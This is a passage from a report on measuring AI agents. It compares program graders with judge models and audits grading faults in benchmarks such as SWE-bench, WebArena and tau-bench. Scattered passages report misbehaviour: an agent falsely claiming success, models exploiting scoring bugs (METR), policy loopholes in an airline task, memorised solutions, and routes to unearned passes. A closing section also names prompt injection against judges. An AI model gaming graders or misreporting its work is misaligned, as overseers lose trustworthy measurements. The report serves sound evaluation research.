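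They measure no residuals but cite two benchmarks that compare prepared checkpoints with continuous work. *ChainSWE* (2026) gives an agent a series of bugs in one code project. In one mode, the agent starts each bug from code in which all earlier bugs have been fixed correctly. In another, it continues from its own patches. Across 304 bugs in 100 series, the average success rate per bug was 58.9% in the first mode and 36.5% in the second. Because each bug counts separately, the drop can't come from multiplying more chances of failure. In 318 of 663 failures on later bugs, the same system had solved the bug from the correct code. On SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. Neither comparison is a horizon residual, since nobody multiplied the stage rates to predict the success of a whole series.

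These results suggest that clean checkpoints make the product too high, whereas in the ten-task test it was too low. Both errors can occur in the same task and partly cancel, so a residual near zero doesn't prove that the stages describe how the agent works.

The residual is also hard to measure for the tasks that motivated the milestone method. Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance, where *m*ᵢ is the number of trials at stage *i* and *m*₀ the number of full trials:

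Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ) / (*m*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) + (1 − P(observed)) / (*m*₀P(observed))

With 100 trials for each of the four repairs and 100 full trials, the stages contribute 0.01 to the variance of the residual and the full trials contribute 0.09. The 95% interval around 1.41 runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the agent could be doing two to nearly eight times worse than expected. In the two-stage example with a success rate of 0.25%, most sets of 100 full trials contain no successes, so the residual can't be calculated for them.

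### Tasks that suit the product

The product is a fair estimate when the task has only one sensible order of steps and each completed stage leaves the agent in much the same position. One of the original Google DeepMind tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, comes close. The agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, and it's hard to think of another order.

If a program has several bugs, any fixed order of milestones excludes agents that fix the bugs in a different order, so the product will probably be too low. It will also be too low if agents can go back and correct mistakes that the stage trials count as final. If the agent in the four-repair example went back and corrected half of its failed repairs, its success rate per repair would rise from 80% to 90%. Its chance of completing all four would then be 66%, while the product would still be 41%. For such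 tasks, Peng and colleagues suggest a simulation that includes retries and branches, but evaluators then have to estimate many more probabilities.

Long projects in which the agent builds on its own earlier work carry the opposite risk, especially if every stage starts from a clean state with a fresh budget. Most unresolved trials in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* ran out of time, so giving the agent another 90 minutes at each stage would measure a different task.

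In tests for dangerous capabilities, underestimates are the more serious error, and the upper limit of the interval doesn't protect against them because it covers only sampling error. Evaluators can compare the product with results from full trials on easier versions of the same task, where full successes are common enough to count. A large gap is a good reason to distrust the product on the hard version. Close agreement is a weaker reason to trust it, because the hard version may have more routes to success and more chances for early mistakes to cause problems later.

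## Deterministic checks compared with judge models

Most of the scores discussed so far came from programs that read files, records and test results. Evaluators often use a judge model instead when a program can hardly assess the work, such as the tone of an email or the layout of a slide, or when an agent works on public websites, where they usually have no database to query.

### How a judge model reaches a verdict

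After the trial, the harness assembles a prompt for the judge, which normally contains the instruction, a record of what the agent did, evidence of the result, and the grading criteria (the rubric). The judge replies with its reasoning and a verdict, and a script converts the verdict into a score. For the expense claim, the evidence could be a screenshot of the finished form, and the rubric could require that the claim list each valid receipt exactly once.

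*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares three designs for judges of web agents. In the first, the judge reads the agent's thoughts and actions and sees the final screen. In the second, another model describes how the pages changed, and the judge then rates the trial from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. In the third, which the paper introduces, the judge receives the agent's reasoning and actions with either a final screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the elements on the page). It states in one reply whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck repeating actions.

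A person or a model can write the rubric. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that models often add requirements that aren't in the task. They also found that when a model writes and applies a rubric in a single call, it tailors the criteria to what the agent did. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, therefore writes the rubric from the task alone, before it receives the trajectory.

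### Both kinds of grader against expert labels

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents based on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on five benchmarks of web tasks. Six experts used the screenshots, actions and reasoning in each trajectory to judge whether the agent had succeeded. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues then compared the expert labels with the verdicts of 12 judge models and the benchmarks' own grading programs on the 1,106 trajectories reserved for testing.

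Precision is the share of a grader's passes that the experts also considered successful. Recall is the share of the experts' successes that the grader passed.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The benchmarks' own programs | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
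| Llama 3.3 with summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Precision depends on how often agents succeed, so false-pass and false-fail rates are easier to compare. The published figures are detailed enough to estimate both rates for WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites.

| Grader on WebArena | Pass rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
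| Experts | 38% | | |
| Programs | 26% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-4o judge | 49% | 23% | 11% |

The programs understate the pass rate by about 12 points, and the judge overstates it by about 10. The experts rank the GPT-4o agent (42.3%) above the Qwen2.5-VL agent (33.3%). Lù and colleagues criticise the programs for reversing that order, but the judge also reverses it, with 50.0% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for Qwen2.5-VL. With fewer than 100 trajectories per agent, small gaps like this could be due to chance.

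The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. On WorkArena, where programs check business records, the programs' precision was 100% and the GPT-4o judge's was 94.6%. On AssistantBench, where programs compare free-text answers from the open web with a stored answer, the programs' precision was 25.0% and the judge's was 77.8%. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which tests a judge called WebJudge on the same data, lists the programs' recall as 91.9% on WorkArena and 12.5% on AssistantBench. Programs that check records can also have low recall, as on the longer tasks of WorkArena++, where it was only 38.5%.

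The expert labels also contain errors. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that the experts had labelled as successes and disputed 8 of them. If the same share of all success labels were wrong, and the programs had rejected every mislabelled trajectory, the programs' true recall would be about 76% instead of 55.9%. This is an extreme case based on a small sample, but it suggests that lenient labels make strict graders look worse than they are.

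### Judges of computer-use agents in 2026

Rosset and colleagues tested three judges on trajectories from Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent. Their own staff labelled 140 trajectories, and annotators from an outside company labelled another 106. They ran the two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their original models and again with GPT-5.2.

| Judge and model | False passes, in-house labels | False fails, in-house labels | False passes, outside labels | False fails, outside labels |
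| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With the newer model, both older judges gave fewer false passes and more false fails on both sets. The Universal Verifier has the fewest false passes but still rejects almost a third of good work. The 8% from the outside set is probably the better estimate of its false-pass rate, because its developers used the in-house set while designing it.

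They credit the improvement to the design and not to the newer model, which is only partly right. Their main measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters when most labels are the same. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model review 150 recorded failures. The two judges agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts, but κ was only 0.71 because both labeled most of the failures genuine and would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

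On the outside set, changing WebVoyager's model raised κ from 0.13 to 0.36. The Universal Verifier reached 0.58 with the same new model, so the model change accounts for about half of the gain from 0.13 to 0.58. People agreed with each other at a κ of 0.53 to 0.57, so the Universal Verifier matches human agreement on a set where humans often disagree.

Pass rates can depend more on the judge than on the agent. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge passes Fara-7B on 74.6% of tasks, while the Universal Verifier passes an agent based on the much stronger GPT-5 on 71.0%.

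Other developers report lower error rates. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), 475 of 480 trajectories that the judge accepted were complete successes, and so were 25 of 480 trajectories that it rejected. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested judges from four model families on 56 failed trajectories. The strictest judge wrongly passed 2 of them, and another passed 10. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, larger judges agreed with people no better than smaller ones, and the full version of GPT-5.4 rejected too much good work. These studies used different tasks and labelling rules, so their results don't show which judge is best, and each judge still needs to be tested on the tasks it will grade.

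Judges are better at recognising a completed step than at assessing one in progress. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step. In 94.1% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting correctly determined whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for a second human. It was much weaker at determining whether a subgoal was possible. On macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 61.9 against 91.6 for humans. It labelled only 5.1% of cases as infeasible, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators, so it would be a poor choice for grading tasks the agent should refuse.

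### What the judge sees and whom it believes

Many of a judge model's errors come from the evidence it receives. In *EVIDENT* (2026), the same judge agreed with humans on 89% to 97% of labels when an earlier step had extracted the relevant evidence, but on only 58% to 72% when it received the raw screenshots. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a Qwen3-VL-Plus judge reached a κ of 0.87 on 518 checkpoints. Its remaining errors arose mainly when another window covered the result or the right state appeared only briefly. A deterministic check that queries an application's saved data doesn't depend on the result being visible.

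A judge may also give credit for something it can't see. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Scale AI, which sells training data for agents. A text-extraction step had removed the charts from a financial memo, and the judge marked the chart requirements as met even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. The memo was a known correct answer, but the judge gave it only 0.5 overall. The score rose to 0.98 when a vision model was used to read the charts.

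The agent's own account can also mislead a judge. In one trial described by Lù and colleagues, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the trial. Another of their experiments suggests that this weakness is general. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with no view of the page, so it evidently based most of its verdicts on what the agent had written and done. Prompt injection, in which the graded text contains instructions to the judge, deliberately exploits the same weakness.

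A database check doesn't depend on the agent's claims, and it is better suited than a judge model to finding unwanted changes. When the GPT-4o mini judge worked from the accessibility tree, the experts found side effects in only 7.2% of the trajectories it flagged for them. Newer judges may do better, but comparing records before and after a trial doesn't require this kind of judgment.

### Repeatability and validity

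Shi and colleagues gave their judge model three identical copies of one piece of work, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score.

This is a difference in reliability, the consistency of a measurement. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it should. *Measurement Without Validity* illustrates the distinction with a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The grader accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Rerunning it can't reveal the mistake, and neither can statistics of agreement between raters, because there is no second rater.

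Random variation in a judge model's scores is often a smaller problem than systematic error. The three scores above have a standard deviation of about 0.09. If a judge's scores varied this much, independently, on each of 100 tasks, the variation would add less than one percentage point to the standard error of the average score. It would matter more for a verdict on a single trial. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a judge's tendency to accept the agent's claims or a faulty rule in a program.

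Programs can be much worse than judge models at grading free text. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study by Gurram in which a grader that searched for fixed strings agreed with humans at a κ of 0.049, which is close to chance. A single GPT-4o mini judge reached 0.567, and a panel of three models reached 0.432. The two humans agreed with each other at 0.835.

Where the environment records the facts, however, programs have generally been measured as more precise than judge models. In the 2025 comparison, WorkArena's record checks reached 100% precision, which only one of the judges using GPT-4o matched. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdict among the 24 WorkArena failures they examined, although a sample that small could miss an error rate of several percent. Abrich's audit found that WorkArena's grader can miss extra edits, so its high precision partly reflects what the tested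 agents happened to do.

Repeatability also makes graders easier to fix. If the expense grader doesn't check the approver, its author can add that check, regrade every saved final state, and see exactly which verdicts changed and why. With a judge model, adding a sentence to the prompt may change verdicts on unrelated requirements, and random variation makes it harder to tell which changes the new sentence caused.

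A program has this advantage only if someone has thought of the right check. Shi and colleagues had coding models write grading programs, then changed the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks. None of the programs failed the altered work; 25 gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by 0.4% to 10.7%. A judge that compared the document with its sources might have detected the error, but Shi and colleagues did not report the same test for their judge.

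### Cost and auditing

A program takes time to write but costs almost nothing to run. A judge can often reuse one general prompt, but its developers pay for every trial. Wang and colleagues sent each trajectory to the judge in one request, which contained up to hundreds of screenshots and averaged about 145,000 input tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $250 at its highest reasoning setting, and the smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost about $15. The token counts suggest that these totals cover all 305 tasks, or about 82 cents per trajectory for Sol and 5 cents for Luna.

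If a program takes $100 of an engineer's time to write and the judge costs 82 cents per trial, the program becomes cheaper after 122 trials of the same task. Comparing 17 models with one trial each takes only 17 trials, but training can easily exceed 122. These figures exclude the cost of checking the judge. Wang and colleagues needed more than 5,000 hours of human work for their labels, though a basic check of a judge needs far fewer hours.

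Programs are also easier to audit. If the expense grader rejects a claim, its log can record that the approver field held the wrong name, and anyone can rerun the check. A judge gives a written explanation, which may be wrong. In *Measurement Without Validity*, three language models classified research papers and quoted the passages they based their answers on. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations were not in the papers. It may also be impossible to rerun the same judge. Dong and colleagues, for example, did not record the exact version of Claude Sonnet they used.

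### Mixed graders

Requirements within the same task can suit different graders. *OSWorld 2.0* uses programs wherever possible and a judge model for the remaining checks, such as whether an edited image looks as requested or an email suits its context. The judge answers yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall rating. Before accepting a judge prompt, the developers test it with each supported judge model on correct results and similar-looking incorrect ones.

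The judge determines only 11.53% of the total score, so errors on a tenth of its share would change the average by at most 1.2 points. Capping the judge's share at half the score on any one task protects the completion rate much less, because one wrongly rejected item makes an otherwise perfect trial incomplete.

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, let the judge abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a checklist from the instruction and the task's existing program, without seeing any trajectory. Each item must quote the instruction, and a script verifies the quotation. GPT-5.4-mini then reads the execution log and marks each item YES, NO or ABSTAIN. Only tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, so the agent's claim that it submitted an expense claim would not be enough. The score is

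*S* = YES / (YES + NO)

With four YES, one NO and three ABSTAIN, the score is 0.8. Leaving out the ABSTAIN items avoids penalising an agent for an incomplete log, but two YES and six ABSTAIN would give a perfect 1.0. The share of items the judge marked YES or NO is therefore reported separately. The program's verdict can count as one more item. If the judge marks all nine items YES but the program fails the trial, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

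Existing tests covered 82.3% of the 713 checklist items across 87 tasks, and new deterministic checks could have covered another 14.9%. The remaining 2.8% required a judge model. These tasks already had deterministic graders, so the share needing a judge model would probably be higher for work such as design or writing.

The checklist also separated official passes from fails better than an overall rating did, with an AUC of 0.689 compared with 0.619. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen fail, with ties counted as half, so random scoring would give 0.5. An AUC of 0.689 is too low for the checklist score to replace the program's verdict, though some mismatch is expected because the checklist measures partial progress and a failed trial can meet every requirement but one.

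A judge can also review a program's rejections and refer doubtful cases to a person. When Dong and colleagues tried this on 150 failures, GPT-5.5 flagged 14 as wrongly rejected and Claude Sonnet flagged 10. Without screenshots, they flagged 8 and 6, respectively. The judge can be useful even if some of its suggestions are wrong, because a person makes the final decision.

### Choosing a grader for each requirement

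Evaluators should usually choose a grader for each requirement separately. A program should check a requirement if the environment stores the data that shows whether it was met and the author can specify every acceptable value or a rule that covers them. In the expense claim, a program should therefore check the receipts, total, approver and status, and confirm that nothing else changed. If the agent must also write a polite note explaining the duplicate receipt, a judge model can assess the note with a few yes-or-no questions. The judge should be given the note itself, not the agent's description of it, and evaluators should measure the judge's errors on labelled examples that include near-misses.

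Judges deserve a larger role where the only available program grades poorly. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that WebJudge with o4-mini did slightly better than the programs on WebArena, with a precision of 81.2% compared with 79.0% and a recall of 58.0% compared with 53.8%. WebJudge also didn't need a separate rule for each task. Judges also allow evaluators to include work that programs can't grade. Excluding all such work would make a benchmark easier to score but would omit much of what people want agents to do.

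Even a strict judge is risky on tasks that agents rarely complete, because false passes distort those results most. With the Universal Verifier's error rates on the outside set, an agent that succeeds in 2% of trials would appear to succeed in about 9%. If no program can verify such rare successes, a person should check every pass, which is feasible because there are few.

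## Graders that score honest work wrongly

An agent that doesn't try to cheat can still get the wrong score. The grader may fail to check a requirement, accept too loose a match, or reject a good solution that the grader's author didn't foresee. The instruction may also be ambiguous, and some tasks are impossible or need no work.

Much of the evidence comes from an audit that Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025. They found flaws in outcome validity in seven of ten benchmarks and flaws in task validity in seven, so at least four had both. They chose popular benchmarks, mostly ones that leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025. Their figures describe the versions available at the time, and they warn that later revisions may give different results.

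### Requirements that the tests leave out

In KernelBench, an agent must rewrite code as a faster GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) that gives the same results. The grader runs the original code and the new kernel on random inputs and compares the outputs. In the version that Zhu and colleagues examined, the grader varied the numbers in the inputs but never their shape or memory layout. A kernel that fails on other shapes or layouts could therefore pass.

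For some functions, even random inputs tested very little. Softmax turns a list of *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel that ignores its input and returns this constant would pass a task that asks for the mean of a softmax. Another task uses a function that returns *x* − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If all the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, a kernel that always returns 0 gives the right output every time.

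To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests to expose them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from an earlier study. The share of correct kernels was 31 percentage points lower than under the original grader. That figure depends partly on what counts as correct, because a kernel that works only for the shape in the task is arguably correct if the instruction asks for nothing more. It also comes from one set of kernels, so the error for other agents could be larger or smaller.

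Hand-written tests can have similar gaps. One SWE-bench task is to fix how seaborn, a plotting library, handles missing values when it fits a curve to data. The test sets both coordinates of five points to missing. One incorrect patch removes missing values from each coordinate's list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. It passes because no point in the test is missing only one coordinate.

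Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that wrong patches passed on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for faults. These passes inflated scores by only about 2%, but they made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. A small grading error can change the order of systems with similar scores.

### Matches that are too loose

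WebArena's graders combine string matching, checks of the websites' data and a judge model. For some questions, the grader checks only that the reply contains the right answer, so an agent that adds irrelevant or contradictory information still passes. For unanswerable questions, the judge accepts an empty reply, and an agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the tasks.

The judge also makes mistakes in arithmetic. One question asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct total is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which adds up to 53, and the judge accepted the answer.

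Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults overstate agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. In their introduction, they attribute the higher figure to string matching, but in their detailed findings they also include the judge's errors. In the comparison by Lù and colleagues, WebArena's programs understated the pass rate by about 12 points, so neither figure is the benchmark's net error.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on WebArena in 2025, it replaced the GPT-4 judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the judge's prompt. This may have reduced the judge's errors, but Anthropic left the rest of the official grader unchanged, including the string matching. The new judge also makes Anthropic's scores harder to compare with results from the original one.

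Loose matching caused a much larger error in CVE-Bench, which tests agents on attacking websites. Zhu and colleagues examined it separately from the ten benchmarks. In one type of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if the agent's guess is right, and a delay confirms the guess. The grader searched the database's log for the command's name, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by including that word in a request even if the database never ran the command. This overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points until the developers corrected the check.

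### Tasks that need no work and tasks that nobody can pass

On τ-bench tasks where the agent should refuse the request, an agent that crashes before its first action gets the same credit as one that looks up the ticket, reads the rules and explains why a change isn't possible. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline section this way, but only 6% of the shop section.

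This error matters more when evaluators measure reliability. The idle agent gets the same result in every trial, so its pass^k is 38% for any number of trials. If an agent's results vary, its pass^k falls as the number of trials rises. An agent that does nothing can therefore appear more reliable than one that handles most requests well but occasionally makes a mistake.

A few other τ-bench tasks require the reply to contain a short piece of text, such as "4", and the database to stay unchanged. An agent that prints the whole database will include the text by accident. Passing these tasks and the refusal tasks would give the agent 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks.

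The airline results have had other problems. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted by Princeton University, removed one agent design's results because the worked examples given to the agent came from the test itself. The leaderboard has since paused updates.

Changes outside the benchmark can make a task impossible. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and their graders look for particular page elements. By 2025, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that this understated the performance of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the agent would have had to do all 13 broken tasks correctly, so the figure looks more like an upper limit than a typical effect.

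### Targets that are too narrow

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic, one problem was that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, a difference of about 0.005%. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions or involved random processes, so nobody could reproduce the expected result exactly. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and also used a less restrictive scaffold, so the grader's errors explain only part of the increase.

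In programming, an overly narrow test often requires a detail that doesn't matter to the user. OpenAI tried to remove such tests in 2024 by creating SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. This second audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

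The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected many correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instruction didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One task asks the agent to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show each variable's type. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the instruction. An agent can produce the right diagrams using a function with another name, but the test file then stops with an import error before any test runs.

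The faults that OpenAI found make SWE-bench scores too low. The seaborn task, also in SWE-bench, has the opposite fault, because a wrong patch passed. The two findings are easy to confuse, and someone who misread the 59.4% as the rate of wrong solutions accepted would conclude that the scores were too high.

The 59.4% also applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It chose them because a capable model often failed them, and unfair tests are more common among such tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher because the other 362 weren't audited, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests evidently accept at least some correct solutions.

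### Instructions that omit what the grader checks

Tasks taken from real software projects often have tests that check for more than the instruction asks. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a change to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs at once. The instruction describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

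Anthropic gives a simpler example from Terminal-Bench. If the instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the test checks only one particular folder, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. The agent usually has nobody to ask where the file should go.

An instruction that contradicts the grader can be worse than an incomplete one, because agents are penalised for following it, which can reverse the order of two models. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that the instructions for some of its tasks gave a target score below the one the grader required. Models that stopped at the target failed, and models that ignored it did better.

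Ordinary language can also be ambiguous in ways that are hard to notice. One task in BIRD, a test of database queries, is to find the name, year of independence and area of "the country with the smallest population". If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns them all and another returns only one. Zhu and colleagues consider both queries correct, but a grader that compares the output with a single reference will reject one of them.

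SWE-Bench Pro, whose instructions give the expected names where they matter, was supposed to have fewer such faults. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation in July because of an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five human engineers per task identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

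In these broken tasks, overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions mainly cause false fails, while tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. The agents judged tests that check too little to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Subtracting these from each total leaves 23.3% and 24.7% of tasks with faults that mainly cause false fails, so the two reviews agree more closely on those faults than on the total.

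*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is near the top of that range, even though its reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter may have missed some faulty tasks, so OpenAI's count could still be too low.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed by the best model. Inadequate tests probably explain some of these passes, and a model may sometimes guess the required names. Others may come from copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already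 dropped the benchmark after finding such copying.

### An airline booking with an unforeseen solution

In one τ²-bench task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to postpone the trip by two days. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the grader counts a refusal as correct. But the policy also allows every passenger to change cabin, and passengers in higher cabins to change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flights, which the grader scored as a failure.

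Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but says that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic's system card, the technical report on the model, is more critical and describes the upgrade as a loophole that leads to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* notes that the card doesn't give Anthropic's opinion of the behaviour.

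The grader was wrong under the written policy. The policy permits each step, and the customer pays the difference in fare, so the list of acceptable outcomes should have included the changed booking. One can also reasonably argue that the solution respects the purpose of the rule. Basic economy tickets are cheap because they are inflexible, and a customer who pays for a flexible ticket has arguably bought the right to change it.

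That argument is much weaker for two variants in the system card. In one, the agent downgrades the ticket again after changing the flights. In the other, it cancels the booking and makes a new one, reasoning that this isn't a modification. Two airline managers could easily disagree about whether either is acceptable, which suggests that the policy needs clearer wording. When Anthropic added that the rule was meant to prevent every route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Under the clearer policy, the agent should refuse, and the original grader would be correct.

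The errors in the airline tasks also affected comparisons between models. Anthropic made a new version of the airline section that fixes the treatment of loopholes, along with other faults in the tasks and grading.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 points |
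| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 points |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 score equally well in the original version but are about ten points apart in the corrected one. Opus 4.1 rises from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to about the same level. Because Anthropic corrected several faults at once, these figures don't show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Anthropic had studied its own models' failures, so it may have found more of the errors that hurt its models than of those that hurt other companies' models. It submitted the corrections to the benchmark's developers and advises against using the original airline section to compare models.

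### Why false fails matter more near the ceiling

A grader that wrongly rejects a share *b* of good work limits even a perfect agent to a score of 1 − *b*. If the grader never accepts bad work, an agent that does the task in a share *p* of trials has a measured pass rate of *p*(1 − *b*), and the share of its recorded failures that are really the grader's errors is

*pb* / (1 − *p* + *pb*)

With *b* = 5%, the results are as follows.

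| Tasks the agent really does | Measured pass rate | Share of recorded failures that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

The grader's error rate is the same in every row, but the agent's real failures become rarer, so false fails make up a larger share of the recorded failures. False fails also make progress look smaller than it is. An agent whose true success rate rises from 95% to 99% has eliminated four-fifths of its failures, but its measured failure rate falls by only about two-fifths.

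SWE-bench Verified was in this position by early 2026. If none of the 82 faulty tasks could be passed, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That rise would have closed more than two-thirds of the gap to 83.6%, though it seems like slow progress when measured against 100%.

The real ceiling is less certain, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework in the task. If these 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks and only the other 51 are impossible, the ceiling is 89.8%.

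A model may therefore score higher in this range because it programs better or because it saw more of the solutions in training. OpenAI found signs of such exposure in every frontier model it tested and stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Running more trials wouldn't solve the problem, because a test that requires a name the task doesn't state will reject every solution without that name each time.

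Correcting a score takes more than an estimate of how often the grader is wrong. In a sample of 500 BIRD tasks, 11.65% of the reference queries were incorrect, and the best system had a measured score of 74.9%. Zhu and colleagues assume that passes and fails are equally likely to be wrong. With *e* as the error rate and *p*₀ as the measured score, their estimate of the true score is

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*₀ = 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749 ≈ 69.1%

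If the faulty references only cause false fails, and affect 11.65% of correct answers, the true score is instead 0.749 / (1 − 0.1165), or 84.8%. This second assumption seems closer to how the grader works, since a wrong reference causes it to reject most correct queries but accept a wrong query only if it gives the same result as the reference. Systems that make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the references would still get false passes. Finding out which estimate is closer requires checking samples of both passes and fails.

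## How agents pass a grader without doing the task

An agent that attempts the task can pass a weak test by luck, but an agent can also pass by targeting the test instead of doing the intended task, which evaluators call reward hacking. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, but the term also covers tests of models that have finished training.

Misunderstood instructions explain only some cases of agents passing a grader without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task setup. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed awareness that users wouldn't want them.

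Whether an action counts as reward hacking depends on what the evaluator intended, which the action alone doesn't reveal. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that consults an existing mathematical proof. This is sensible if the user wants a proof, but it is cheating if the user is assessing whether the agent can do independent research. Evaluators need an instruction or a setting that makes the expectation clear before they count such an action as reward hacking.

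### Three routes to an unearned pass

An agent can find the answer, influence the grader, or meet the letter of a weak rule.

An agent takes the first route when it copies a finished expense claim left behind in the environment. A grader that checks only the final state can't detect this, because the records are correct and the evidence of copying is in the trajectory.

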